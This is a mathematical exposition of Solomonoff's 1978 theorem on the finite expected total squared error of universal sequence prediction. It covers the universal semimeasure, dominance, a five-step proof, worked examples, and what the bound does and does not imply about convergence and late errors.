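# Solomonoff's 1978 theorem: a finite bound on the total squared error of universal prediction

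## What the theorem says and the ideas it needs

Solomonoff's 1978 theorem is a result in algorithmic information theory, which measures an object's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. The theorem is about predicting a sequence of 0s and 1s without knowing what process generates them. In the early 1960s, Ray Solomonoff (1926–2009) had described a method of prediction that draws on every program of a universal computer. In 1978 he proved that the method's squared errors, added up over an endless sequence, have a finite expected total, provided that some program can calculate the true probabilities. The bound on that total is proportional to the length of the shortest such program and does not grow with the number of bits.

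### The task and the source

Bits arrive one at a time. Before each one, the predictor is given all the earlier bits and outputs a probability that the next will be 1. An unknown source, written μ, generates the bits, and its own probability of producing a 1 may depend on all the earlier bits. The predictor's error is the difference between these two probabilities. If the source is a fair coin, for example, a forecast of ½ has zero error on every toss, even though about half of all guesses at the tosses will be wrong.

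Mathematically, the source is a measure. Sterkenburg's *Solomonoff Induction* (2026) gives the standard definition, in which a measure μ assigns to each finite string x the probability μ(x) that the sequence begins with x. The empty string must have probability 1, and μ(x0) + μ(x1) must equal μ(x), because either a 0 or a 1 must follow x. The predicted probability of a 1 after x, written μ(1 | x), is μ(x1)/μ(x).

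The simplest example is the uniform measure, which describes a fair coin. It assigns probability 2⁻ⁿ to every string of n bits, so 011 has probability 1/8. A source that produces 0 with probability 0.7 and 1 with probability 0.3, independently each time, assigns 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.063 to the same string. A fixed sequence such as 010101… also defines a measure, which assigns probability 1 to each string that begins the sequence and 0 to every other string. The theorem therefore covers strict patterns, pure chance and mixtures of the two.

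A measure μ is computable if some program can calculate μ(x) for any given x, to any desired precision. All three examples are computable, but a coin's measure is not if no program can generate the digits of its bias. The theorem's only assumption about the source is that its measure is computable.

### The universal predictor

Solomonoff's predictor starts from a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can imitate any other computer given the right program. *The Application of Algorithmic Probability to Problems in Artificial Intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1986) describes one with three tapes. The machine reads its input tape and writes its output tape in one direction only, and it moves back and forth freely on a third tape for its working. Because the output is one-way, the machine can never change a bit it has written. If the input s yields the output y, then any longer input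 that begins with s yields an output that begins with y.

Now let fair coin flips supply the input. The universal semimeasure M(x) is the probability that the machine's output begins with x:

$$M(x)=\sum_{p}2^{-|p|}$$

Here p runs over the minimal inputs that make the machine's output begin with x, and |p| is the length of p in bits. An input is minimal if, without its last bit, the output would no longer begin with x. Without this condition, the sum would count the same sequence of coin flips many times.

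A string of one hundred 1s shows how M differs from the fair coin. The coin assigns it 2⁻¹⁰⁰, about 10⁻³⁰, the same as any other string of that length. If a 20-bit program makes the machine print 1s without end, M assigns the string at least 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million. M favors regular strings because they have short programs, which coin flips are more likely to produce than long ones.

M is not quite a measure. Some programs print x and then run forever without printing anything more. They count towards M(x) but not towards M(x0) or M(x1), so the probabilities of the two continuations add up to less than M(x). A function that allows this shortfall is called a semimeasure. For example, if M(x) = 0.10, M(x0) = 0.06 and M(x1) = 0.02, the missing 0.02 belongs to programs that print nothing after x. The predicted probabilities are then 0.6 for a 0 and 0.2 for a 1, which add up to only 0.8.

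Solomonoff's remedy was to rescale at every step. The normalized form M′ has M′ = 1 for the empty string, and after that

$$M'(x0)=\frac{M(x0)}{M(x0)+M(x1)}\,M'(x)$$

with the matching formula for x1. In the example the forecasts become 0.75 and 0.25. The leak is in any case limited. *Abstracts of Selected Publications of Ray Solomonoff* includes a 2008 abstract in which he adds up, over all positions in the sequence, the probability that the machine prints no next bit. The expected sum is at most k ln 2, where k is the complexity of the source.

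The last idea the theorem needs is the complexity K(μ), the length in bits of the shortest program that computes μ on the chosen universal machine. K(μ) is tiny for a fair coin. For a coin whose bias has a thousand arbitrary binary digits, it is a little over a thousand bits, because the program has to contain the digits.

### The statement

M has a property that later authors call dominance over μ, which means that there is a constant w > 0 such that M(x) ≥ w·μ(x) for every string x. This holds because the coin flips fed to the machine have some chance of producing a program that imitates μ. The constant w depends on μ but not on x, and it is roughly 2^(−K(μ)). If K(μ) is 10, M never assigns a string less than about a thousandth of its true probability, however long the string is. Rescaling only raises the values, so M′ has the property too.

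The theorem is this. For every computable measure μ,

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\mathbf{E}_{\mu}\Big[\big(M'(1\mid x_{<n})-\mu(1\mid x_{<n})\big)^2\Big]\;\le\;\tfrac12\ln\tfrac1w\;\approx\;\tfrac12\,K(\mu)\ln 2$$

where x with the subscript <n stands for the first n − 1 bits, and the symbol E with subscript μ for an average over the sequences that μ might generate, each weighted by its probability. In words: take the squared gap between the predicted and the true probability of a 1, add these up over the whole sequence, and average over what the source might have produced. A source with a 100-bit description has a ceiling of about 34.7. The same ceiling applies after a thousand bits and after a billion. Nobody has to know μ or K(μ) in order to define M′, which is the same function for every source.

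### Which constant: K(μ) ln 2 or half of it

The theorem appears with two different constants. Solomonoff's 1978 abstract gives the bound as −½ ln C, where C is the dominance constant w. Substituting 2^(−K(μ)) for C gives ½·K(μ)·ln 2. His 1986 paper gives b ln √2 for a source with a b-bit program, which is the same bound because ln √2 is half of ln 2. *Algorithmic probability* (Hutter, Legg and Vitanyi, 2007) also gives K(μ)(ln 2)/2, though it measures the error in the probability that the next bit is 0, instead of the probability that it is 1.

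The larger bound, K(μ)·ln 2, applies to a different sum, in which many later authors add the squared error on 0 and the squared error on 1 at each step. Solomonoff does the same in *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction* (2003) when he extends the result to sequences with three symbols, and his bound there is k ln 2. *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Loef Random Sequences* (Hutter and Muchnik, 2007) gives ½ ln w⁻¹ as Solomonoff's bound and ln w⁻¹ for the later variants.

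For M′ the two versions are equivalent. Its two forecasts add up to 1, so an error of 0.1 on one symbol comes with an error of 0.1 on the other, and the squared error summed over both symbols is always twice the squared error on one. This doesn't hold for the unnormalized M. If the source assigns 0.7 to a 1 and 0.3 to a 0, while M assigns 0.6 and 0.35, the squared errors are 0.01 and 0.0025, and their sum is not twice either of them. Both bounds still hold for M, but we have to specify which error we are summing.

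Solomonoff omits a minus sign when he restates the theorem in 2003 and again in a 2009 chapter. He writes that the logarithm of the dominance constant is approximately K ln 2, but the constant is below 1, so its logarithm is negative, approximately −K ln 2.

The "≈" in the theorem leaves out a constant. K(μ) is the length in bits of a program that *calculates* the probabilities in μ, but the input that contributes to M must make the machine *print bits* with those probabilities. A fixed routine converts the first into the second, using further coin flips to draw each bit. If the routine is c bits long, w is 2 to the power −(K(μ) + c), and the one-symbol bound becomes ½·(K(μ) + c)·ln 2. The number c depends on the machine and on the exact definition of M, but not on the source. If c is 10, it adds about 3.5 to the one-symbol bound. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*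 treats the corresponding factor between two definitions of M as irrelevant, which is reasonable when K(μ) is large. For a source with a five-bit description, c could easily account for more of the bound than K(μ) does.

The constant c vanishes if M is defined as a weighted sum of all the candidate semimeasures, with each weighted by exactly 2 to the power of minus its description length. Solomonoff builds his predictor for the three-symbol case in nearly this way, and remarks that his bound has no additive terms. Even then the bound depends on the machine, because K(μ) does. The lengths of the shortest programs for μ on two universal machines differ by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of the program needed to make one machine imitate the other, but the theory does not guarantee that this number is small.

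### From 1964 to 1978

Solomonoff first set out the idea in a February 1960 report for the Zator Company, a small research firm in Cambridge, Massachusetts (Grace Solomonoff, 2026, *Ray Solomonoff and The New Probability*). A fuller account followed in 1964 in the two-part paper *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference*, which offered several models of prediction but little rigorous proof that any of them worked. By 1967 he was reporting that the models were effectively equivalent and gave the correct probabilities for long enough sequences. The abstract of that report gives no rate of convergence.

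Leonid Levin supplied the rigorous framework. He was a student of Andrey Kolmogorov, the Russian mathematician who had independently arrived at the same notion of complexity. Sterkenburg writes that Levin, in work of 1970 and 1971, made precise the class of functions to which M belongs. Levin also proved that M dominates every semimeasure whose values a program can approach from below, a class broader than the computable measures. Solomonoff preferred the normalized M′. He notes in the 1978 abstract that its dominance follows directly from the results of D. G. Willis, who in 1970 had studied probability measures built on machines that are not universal.

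Dominance was already known when *Complexity-Based Induction Systems: Comparisons and Convergence Theorems* appeared in the July 1978 issue of *IEEE Transactions on Information Theory*. The paper's new result was a bound on prediction error, which Solomonoff derived from dominance. Peter Gács later showed that the theorem also holds for M without normalization. Solomonoff still preferred M′ because its dominance constant is larger and its error bound is therefore smaller.

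The "comparisons" in the title include one with b*, a measure proposed by the information theorist Thomas Cover. Solomonoff found M′ superior to it in both total squared error and the winnings of a gambler who bets by it. The two criteria are related. A gambler who starts with one dollar and, at even odds, always splits the whole stake between 0 and 1 in the proportions that M′ assigns will hold 2ⁿ·M′(x) dollars after the n bits of a string x. A rival who knows the source and bets by μ will hold 2ⁿ·μ(x). By dominance, the gambler using M′ always has at least w times as much as the rival, however long they play. The paper also used M′ to define the entropy of a finite string as −log₂ M′(x). Under this definition, the entropy of two strings together is exactly the entropy of the first plus that of the second given the first, whereas Gregory Chaitin's earlier definition leaves an error term.

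Solomonoff used the word "adequacy" in two 1975 abstracts and "convergence" in the title of the 1978 paper. The term that caught on in his later writing, "completeness", appears in the 1986 paper, much of which comes from an August 1984 workshop talk. In that paper, he explains completeness as a guarantee that the system will discover any describable regularity in the data from "a relatively small sample of the data". This definition doesn't include squared errors or an average over what the source might produce. Solomonoff (2009), in *Algorithmic Probability*, repeats it almost word for word, then states the 1978 bound after the words "More exactly".

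## Proving the bound step by step

The theorem follows from dominance in a few lines of algebra and one derivative. Dominance relates the probabilities that M and μ assign to whole strings. The proof converts this relation into a bound on total logarithmic loss, divides the total among the bits, and shows that the squared error at each bit is at most half that bit's share.

### Step 1: dominance

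One way to build M starts from a list of candidates. A semimeasure is lower semicomputable if a program can approach each of its values from below, perhaps without ever knowing how close it has come. Levin showed that a program can list all of these semimeasures, with some repeats. Give each candidate ν the weight 2^(−K(ν)) and add them up:

$$M(x)=\sum_{\nu}2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(x)$$

The programs that define K are self-delimiting, which means that no program is the beginning of another. The weights therefore add up to at most 1, and the sum is again a semimeasure. Every computable measure is on the list, including μ. Since no term is negative, dropping every term but μ's can only lower the sum:

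$$M(x)\ \ge\ 2^{-K(\mu)}\,\mu(x)$$

This completes the proof of dominance for this version of M. The list includes semimeasures because no program can list all the computable measures and nothing else. The proof still works with the extra terms because it discards them.

Dominance also follows from the coin-flip definition of M, and *Universal Semimeasures* (Hay, 2007) derives it this way with every constant explicit. We first need a machine that turns fair coin flips into bits with μ's probabilities. For the source that produces 0 with probability 0.7, the machine reads the flips as the binary digits of a random number u between 0 and 1. It prints 0 if u is below 0.7 and 1 if u is above, as soon as the flips determine which. If the first flip is 0, u is below 0.5 and the machine prints 0. If the first two flips are 1 and 1, u is above 0.75 and the machine prints 1. After 1 and then 0, u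 could be on either side of 0.7, so the machine reads another flip. For later bits it subdivides the interval in the same way.

A universal machine can simulate this one when its input begins with a suitable prefix of k bits. Coin flips produce the prefix with probability 2⁻ᵏ, and the flips after it make the output begin with x with probability μ(x). Other inputs may also produce x, so M(x) ≥ 2⁻ᵏ·μ(x). In Hay's simplest example, the prefix for machine number i on the list is i zeros followed by a 1, which takes i + 1 bits. A more efficient code reduces k to K(μ) plus the machine-dependent constant c.

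The normalized form M′ is never smaller than M, as Hutter, in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, notes. The proof is by induction on the length of the string. For the empty string M′ is 1 and M is at most 1. If M′(x) ≥ M(x), then

$$M'(x0)=M(x0)\cdot\frac{M'(x)}{M(x0)+M(x1)}\ \ge\ M(x0)$$

because M(x0) + M(x1) ≤ M(x) ≤ M′(x), which makes the fraction at least 1. The same holds for x1. So M′(x) ≥ w·μ(x) for every x, with the same w that works for M or a larger one.

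### Step 2: logarithms

Rearranging dominance and taking natural logarithms gives

$$\ln\frac{\mu(x)}{M'(x)}\ \le\ \ln\frac1w$$

for every string x that μ can produce. A predictor's log loss on a string is minus the logarithm of the probability it assigned to that string. The inequality therefore means that the log loss of M′ exceeds that of μ by at most ln(1/w), on every string and not just on average. Hay defines dominance in this form.

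Now average the left side over all n-bit strings, weighting each by its true probability. The result is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between μ and M′ on the first n bits:

$$D_n=\sum_{x\,:\,|x|=n}\mu(x)\,\ln\frac{\mu(x)}{M'(x)}\ \le\ \ln\frac1w\ \approx\ K(\mu)\ln 2$$

Every number in the average is at most ln(1/w), so the average is too. This bound does not depend on n. Natural logarithms give the divergence in nats, and the factor ln 2 in the theorem converts bits to nats, since one bit is ln 2 ≈ 0.693 nats.

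### Step 3: the chain rule

The probability of a string is the product of the predicted probabilities of its bits, so the logarithm of a ratio of two such products is a sum. For the string 011,

$$\ln\frac{\mu(011)}{M'(011)}=\ln\frac{\mu(0)}{M'(0)}+\ln\frac{\mu(1\mid 0)}{M'(1\mid 0)}+\ln\frac{\mu(1\mid 01)}{M'(1\mid 01)}$$

Averaging over strings splits the total divergence into expected one-step divergences:

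$$D_n=\sum_{k=1}^{n}\mathbf{E}_\mu\big[d_k\big],\qquad d_k=\sum_{a\in\{0,1\}}\mu(a\mid x_{<k})\,\ln\frac{\mu(a\mid x_{<k})}{M'(a\mid x_{<k})}$$

Hutter's *Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary Sequences* sets out the calculation line by line. The logarithm for bit k doesn't depend on any later bit, so averaging it over k-bit strings gives the same result as averaging it over n-bit strings. This step is an exact identity. The expected divergences over the whole infinite sequence add up to at most ln(1/w) nats, so a large divergence at one bit leaves less for the others.

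### Step 4: from logarithms to squares

Fix the earlier bits, and let p be the true probability of a 1 and q the predicted one. The claim is that

$$p\ln\frac pq+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}\ \ge\ 2(p-q)^2$$

Hutter uses this inequality in both papers and leaves out the proof as well known. It takes one derivative. Let f(q) be the left side minus the right side, with p held fixed. When q = p both sides are zero, so f(p) = 0. Differentiating in q gives

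$$f'(q)=-\frac pq+\frac{1-p}{1-q}+4(p-q)=(q-p)\left[\frac{1}{q(1-q)}-4\right]$$

The product q(1 − q) is at most ¼, so the bracket is never negative. Therefore f decreases when q < p and increases when q > p. Its minimum is f(p) = 0, which proves the claim.

If p is 0 or 1, one term on the left vanishes and the same argument applies. If q were 0 while p was positive, the divergence would be infinite, but dominance rules this out because M′ gives positive probability to every string that μ can produce.

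The two sides of the inequality are almost equal for p = 0.7 and q = 0.6, where the left side is 0.0216 and the right side is 0.02. The gap is larger for p = 1 and q = 0.5, where they are 0.693 and 0.5. No constant larger than 2 would work, because for p = ½ the ratio of the divergence to (p − q)² approaches 2 as q approaches p.

### Step 5: adding up

Apply the inequality at every bit, take expectations, and add:

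$$2\sum_{k=1}^{n}\mathbf{E}_\mu\Big[\big(M'(1\mid x_{<k})-\mu(1\mid x_{<k})\big)^2\Big]\ \le\ D_n\ \le\ \ln\frac1w$$

Dividing both sides by 2 shows that the sum on the left is at most ½ ln(1/w), which doesn't depend on n. Since the sum never decreases as n grows, it has a finite limit that is also at most ½ ln(1/w), which is Solomonoff's theorem.

The proof requires only that M′ be a measure that dominates μ. In 2003 Solomonoff generalized the result to let the dominance constant shrink with the length of the string. If one measure assigns each n-bit string at least α(n) times the probability that another does, the total squared error over n bits is at most ½ ln(1/α(n)). For example, Laplace's rule predicts a 1 with probability (k + 1)/(n + 2) after k 1s in n tosses of a coin. It assigns each n-bit string at least 1/(n + 1) times the probability that any coin of fixed bias would. Its total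 squared error is therefore at most ½ ln(n + 1), which is about 3.5 for a thousand tosses and grows slowly without limit, unlike the constant bound for M′.

### A check by hand

A small example replaces the infinite list with two candidates, "always 1" and a fair coin, each with weight ½. Their mixture is a proper measure and dominates both candidates with w = ½, so the bound on its one-symbol error is ½ ln 2 ≈ 0.347.

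In *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet*, Hutter writes any mixture's forecast as an average of its candidates' forecasts, with weights that change after each bit according to how well each candidate predicted it. If "always 1" is true, the coin's weight falls from 1/2 to 1/3, 1/5, 1/9 and so on. The coin gives 0 a probability of 1/2, so the mixture's error at bit n is half the coin's weight, or 1/(2ⁿ + 2).

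| Bit | Coin's weight before the bit | Forecast of a 1 | Error | Squared error | Log loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0.750 | 0.250 | 0.0625 | 0.288 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 0.833 | 0.167 | 0.0278 | 0.182 |
| 3 | 1/5 | 0.900 | 0.100 | 0.0100 | 0.105 |
| 4 | 1/9 | 0.944 | 0.056 | 0.0031 | 0.057 |
| 5 | 1/17 | 0.971 | 0.029 | 0.0009 | 0.030 |
| All bits | | | | 0.105 | 0.693 |

The squared errors total about 0.105, less than a third of the bound. The total log loss, however, tends to its upper bound, ln 2, because the mixture gives n 1s in a row the probability ½ + ½·2⁻ⁿ. Steps 2 and 3 are therefore tight here, and the slack comes from Step 4. At the first bit, for instance, the log loss is 0.288, while twice the squared error is 0.125.

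If the fair coin is the true source instead, the same mixture's forecasts are wrong until the first 0 appears and exactly right from then on. The expected total squared error is about 0.21, again below 0.347, and the total divergence is again ln 2.

### Where a proof can slip

Units are the easiest thing to get wrong, because K(μ) is in bits while the inequality in Step 4 is in nats. With logarithms to base 2, the total divergence is at most K(μ), and the one-step divergence is at least (2/ln 2)(p − q)², about 2.89(p − q)². Together, these give the same bound as before. Combining K(μ) from the base-2 version with the constant 2 from the natural-log version gives ½·K(μ), which is a true bound but 44% larger than necessary. The opposite mix-up gives about 0.24·K(μ), which the proof doesn't support.

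Two almost identical formulas for the total squared error give bounds that differ by a factor of two because they weight the errors differently. In his July 2000 slides, *Error Bounds for Universal Solomonoff Sequence Prediction*, Hutter (2000) weights the squared error on each symbol by the probability of the string up to and including that symbol, which averages the errors on 0 and 1. In his paper on nonbinary sequences, he weights it by the probability of the string *before* the symbol, which adds the two errors and so doubles the bound.

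The two-symbol form carries over to larger alphabets. Hutter splits the symbols into two groups, those whose probability the predictor overestimates and the rest, and applies the binary inequality to the groups' total probabilities. Merging symbols into groups never raises the divergence, and the squared errors on all the symbols add up to at most twice the squared error on one group's total. The bound therefore remains ln(1/w) for any finite alphabet.

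A more serious mistake is to assume that dominance also holds for the predicted probabilities. The fact that M(x) ≥ w·μ(x) for every x does not imply that M(0 | x) ≥ w·μ(0 | x), as the two-candidate mixture shows. If the true source is the fair coin and the first bit is a 1, the mixture predicts a 0 next with probability 1/6, but w times the true probability is 1/4. After ten 1s in a row, the mixture's probability of a 0 is only 1/2,050, while the true probability is still 1/2. The theorem still holds because a fair coin produces ten 1s in a row with probability only 1/1,024, so this large error adds little to the expected total. A correct proof applies dominance to whole strings, then divides the result among the bits.

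### Forecasts that add up to less than 1

For M itself, the proof above has a gap in Step 4. It writes the two forecasts as q and 1 − q, but M's forecasts may fall short of 1 in total. Let q₁ be M's forecast for a 1 and q₀ its forecast for a 0. Since q₀ is at most 1 − q₁, and a smaller forecast means a larger log loss, the shortfall works in the proof's favor:

$$p\ln\frac{p}{q_1}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{q_0}\ \ge\ p\ln\frac{p}{q_1}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q_1}\ \ge\ 2(p-q_1)^2$$

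The other steps apply to M unchanged, except that the weighted-sum version may give the empty string a probability below 1. This adds a positive term to the total divergence and leaves less for the individual bits, so the one-symbol bound holds for M too, as Gács showed. *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Vitányi and Li, 2008) states the theorem directly for M. Swapping 0 and 1 shows that the divergence is also at least twice the squared error on 0. Averaging the two inequalities gives the two-symbol bound.

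The lost probability obeys a similar limit. At each step it is u = 1 − (q₀ + q₁), the amount by which M's two forecasts fall short of 1. For positive numbers a and b, a ln(a/b) ≥ a − b, an inequality that *Uniform test of algorithmic randomness over a general space* uses to compare measures with different totals. Applying it to each symbol, with a as the true probability and b as the forecast, and adding the results shows that the one-step divergence is at least u. The expected sum of u over the whole sequence is therefore at most ln(1/w), or about K(μ)·ln 2, the bound in Solomonoff's 2008 abstract.

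Rescaling recovers the loss. It multiplies both forecasts by 1/(1 − u), so it lowers the log loss by −ln(1 − u) whichever bit comes next. When u is 0.2, the saving is 0.223 nats. Because −ln(1 − u) is at least u, the errors of M′ and the lost probability of M have to fit under one ceiling:

$$2\times(\text{total one-symbol error of }M')\;+\;(\text{total lost probability of }M)\ \le\ \ln\frac1w$$

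Both totals are expected values, and w is the constant for M. Suppose that ln(1/w) is 69.3, as it is for a 100-bit description when c is zero, and that M loses a total of 20. The upper bound on the error of M′ then drops from 34.7 to about 24.7.

Solomonoff writes that the bound for M is "much larger" than the bound for M′, but he doesn't say by how much. The difference depends on the machine and the source. He also writes that his rescaling makes the ratio M′(x)/M(x) as large as possible for all x. This cannot be literally true of every string, because each measure assigns the n-bit strings a total probability of 1. If one measure is larger than another on some n-bit string, it must be smaller on a different one.

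Rescaling M's predictions to sum to 1 always lowers the log loss. It also lowers the bound on the total squared error, but it can raise the error at a single step. Suppose M predicts a 0 with probability 0.6 and a 1 with probability 0.2, and the true probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. M's squared error, summed over both symbols, is 0.04. Rescaling changes the predictions to 0.75 and 0.25 and raises the error to 0.045.

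A program can approximate M(x) from below, but not M′(x), because M′(x) is a product of ratios and its approximations may move down as well as up. Hutter doesn't see this as a reason to keep M, because the probabilities M predicts are ratios too, so they also lack this property.

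## Drawing conclusions from a finite total error

The 1978 theorem bounds the total squared error averaged over all the sequences that μ might generate. Most uses of the theorem draw conclusions about something else, such as a single sequence, a single step or the number of mistakes. Some of these conclusions follow from the theorem in a line or two, and others are false.

### Convergence and the number of large errors

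Let S be the total squared error on one infinite sequence. The theorem bounds the average of S by ½·K(μ)·ln 2, leaving out the machine's constant c. If S were infinite with any positive probability, its average would be infinite too, so S is finite with μ-probability 1. A series of squares can have a finite total only if its terms tend to 0. The difference between M's forecast and μ's therefore tends to 0 with μ-probability 1, which is called almost-sure convergence.

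The same total limits how often the forecasts can be far apart. Every step with a gap of at least ε adds at least ε² to S, so there are at most S/ε² such steps. Taking averages gives

$$\mathbf{E}_\mu\big[\text{number of steps with a gap of at least }\varepsilon\big]\ \le\ \frac{K(\mu)\ln 2}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

For a source with a 100-bit description, S is at most 34.7 on average. However long the sequence runs, the expected number of steps is at most about 3,466 for gaps of 0.1 or more and about 139 for gaps of 0.5 or more. The true numbers may be far lower. For the earlier mixture of "always 1" and a fair coin, the bound is 34.7 steps with a gap of 0.1 or more, but only three occur when "always 1" is true.

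### How far a single run can exceed the average

An average of 34.7 doesn't rule out a much larger total on an unlucky sequence. By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative quantity with average m reaches a or more with probability at most m/a. So S has at most a 10% chance of reaching 347 and at most a 1% chance of reaching 3,466.

Hutter and Muchnik (2006), in *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences*, proved a much stronger limit. They measure error by the Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of probabilities. If p is the true probability of a 1 and q is the forecast of M′, the distance at step n is

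$$h_n=\big(\sqrt q-\sqrt p\big)^2+\big(\sqrt{1-q}-\sqrt{1-p}\big)^2$$

The squared gap (p − q)² is never larger than this. The proof builds a third measure R, whose forecasts are proportional to the geometric mean of the other two, √(pq) for a 1 and √((1 − p)(1 − q)) for a 0. These two numbers add up to 1 − hₙ/2, which is at most e^(−hₙ/2), so R has to divide by that sum at each step. Multiplying the forecasts along a string x and using M′(x) ≥ w·μ(x) gives

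$$R(x)\ \ge\ \sqrt w\;\mu(x)\,\exp\Big(\tfrac12\sum_n h_n\Big)$$

The values of R over all strings of a given length add up to 1, so the average of exp(½Σhₙ) is at most 1/√w. Applying Markov's inequality to this exponential, instead of to the sum itself, yields

$$\mathbf{P}_\mu\Big[\sum_n h_n\ \ge\ \ln\tfrac1w+a\Big]\ \le\ e^{-a/2}$$

For the 100-bit source, ln(1/w) is 69.3. Taking a = 9.2 makes the right side 1%, so S stays below 78.6 with probability at least 99%. Markov's inequality alone gives a bound of 3,466 at the same probability.

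### Sequences without chance

A stronger result holds if μ gives probability 1 to a single sequence, such as the binary digits of π. Let q be the probability M gives to the actual next bit. The error is 1 − q, which is never more than the log loss −ln q. The log losses add up to at most K(μ)·ln 2, so *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* concludes that the unsquared errors do too. This total is not an average over sequences, because there is only one.

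Each step on which M gives the correct bit a probability of ½ or less adds at least ln 2 to the total log loss, so there can be at most K(μ) such steps. Someone who always guesses the bit to which M′ gives the higher probability will therefore make at most 100 mistakes on a sequence with a 100-bit description. The order of magnitude of this bound can't be improved for binary sequences in general, since each bit reveals at most one bit of information about the source.

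The table gives the limits for a 100-bit description, again without the constant c.

| Gap of at least | Any source, expected number of steps | Any source, number of steps with 99% probability | Fixed sequence, number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 139 | 314 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 3,466 | 7,852 | 657 |
| 0.01 | 346,574 | 785,250 | 6,896 |

### Wrong guesses

For sources that involve chance, such as the fair coin, the theorem doesn't limit the number of wrong guesses. Hutter bounds mistakes separately, for predictors that guess 1 with the probability they assign to it. If the predictor that knows μ makes E mistakes on average, the one that uses M′ makes at most H + √(2EH) more, where H, the KL divergence between μ and M′, is at most ln(1/w). With a 100-bit source and 500,000 expected mistakes in a million guesses, the excess is at most about 8,400. If E stays finite forever, so does the expected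 number of mistakes made with M′. The squared-error bound alone would not guarantee this, because it allows mistake rates of 1/n² for μ and 1/n for M′, and only the first has a finite sum. For decisions with losses between 0 and 1, half the squared difference between the expected losses from acting on M and on μ has an expected total of at most ln(1/w).

### Errors can come late

The bound on the number of large errors does not limit how late they can occur. Hutter (2003) writes in *On the Existence and Convergence of Computable Universal Priors*, "Nothing can be said for which t these deviations occur."

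Suppose the source prints n ones and then zeros forever. After the last 1, the true probability of a 0 is 1, but M's forecast for it is 2^(−K(n)), up to a constant factor, where K(n) is the length of the shortest program that prints the number n. This is because M gives a run of n ones at least some fixed probability, since a short program prints ones forever. No sequence can begin with two of the strings 10, 110, 1110 and so on, so their probabilities add up to at most 1. Each gets roughly the probability that coin flips produce a program for its n.

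If n is a number near one million with no pattern in its 20 binary digits, K(n) is about 20 or more. M then assigns a probability on the order of one in a million to a 0, so its error is almost 1. This is consistent with the theorem because a program for the source has to contain n, so K(μ) is also at least about 20. M's log loss on that 0 is about K(n)·ln 2, which is nearly the entire bound that the theorem's proof gives for the whole sequence.

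Knowing K(μ) would not help to set a date after which M makes no large error. Suppose that some computable rule f, increasing in k, gave one such date f(k) for all sources with a description of k bits or fewer. The source that prints f(k) ones and then zeros has a program that needs only the fixed rule f and the number k, which takes about 2·log₂ k bits plus a constant. For large k this is well below k bits, yet M makes an error close to 1 immediately after f(k), so no such rule exists.

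Solomonoff discusses a similar case, in which a system has answered many questions about algebra and is then given questions about linguistics. Strictly speaking, k, the length of the source's description, stays the same at the switch, although he writes that it suddenly increases. A source that later produces linguistics questions has the longer description from the start, so the larger bound applies throughout.

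We can say more about future errors once we have seen some data. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* shows that after a string x of length l, the expected squared error still to come is at most

$$\big(K(\mu\mid x)+K(l)\big)\ln 2+\text{a constant}$$

where K(μ | x) is the length of the shortest program that computes μ when given x. The paper's example is a sequence that repeats one patternless image of 512 × 512 pixels, with each image counting as one symbol. The image takes about 6.3 million bits to describe, so the original bound is in the millions. After the first image, K(μ | x) is close to zero and the bound on all later error is a small constant.

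The term K(l) is necessary because K(μ | x) alone can be too small to bound the remaining error. In the example of n ones followed by zeros, a program given the ones can compute μ by counting them, so K(μ | x) is almost zero just before the large error. The paper's second bound avoids K(l) by using a program that computes μ from x without information about where x ends, but it adds a term for how untypical x is of the source. For a sequence that endlessly repeats a block of n zeros and a 1, the second bound lowers the limit on the error after the first block from about K(n) to about K(K(n)), the complexity of the number K(n), which is much smaller.

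### "More rapidly than 1/n"

A finite total doesn't require the expected squared error at step n to decrease faster than 1/n. In his 2003 paper, Solomonoff infers from the finite total that the errors in individual bits "must decrease more rapidly than 1/n", and Vitányi and Li write the same of the expected squared error at step n. This would be true if the squared errors never increased from one step to the next. But suppose the expected squared error is 1/k² at step n = 2ᵏ, for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and zero at all other steps. The total is π²/6, about 1.64. At step 1,048,576, where k = 20, the squared error is 1/400, about 2,600 times 1/n, and this ratio grows without limit as k increases.

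M behaves this way even on a sequence of all ones. After n ones, its forecast of a 0 is about 2^(−K(n)), which is larger when n is easy to describe. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) point out in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* that M gives a 0 more probability after 1,000,000 ones than after 982,093. For n = 2ᵏ, a program only needs to specify k, which takes at most about 2·log₂ k bits. M's error after 2ᵏ ones is therefore at least a constant times 1/k², and its squared error is at least a constant times 1/k⁴. Both are eventually far larger than 1/2ᵏ.

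A finite total does imply that the expected squared error at step n is below 1/n for all but a vanishing fraction of steps. Call a step bad if its expected squared error is 1/n or more. The sum of 1/n over the bad steps is then finite, so its terms beyond some step m add up to less than, say, 0.01. Each bad step between m and N contributes at least 1/N to that sum, so there are fewer than 0.01·N such steps. As N grows, the fraction of bad steps among the first N falls below 1%, and the same argument works for any other percentage.

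The remark also has to refer to *squared* errors. A squared error of 1/n is a gap of 1/√n, which is 0.01 at step 10,000. Hutter notes that even if the gap shrank at every step, we could conclude only that it falls faster than 1/√n. For a fixed sequence, the unsquared errors have a finite total, so the gap itself is below 1/n at all but a vanishing fraction of steps.

### Difference and ratio

Hutter derives from Solomonoff's result that the difference between M's forecast and μ's tends to 0 with μ-probability 1. Vitányi and Li write that the same result is "not strong enough" to make the conditional probabilities converge with μ-probability 1. Their statement is correct about the ratio of the two forecasts, which they go on to prove tends to 1, but it is too broad because it also covers the difference.

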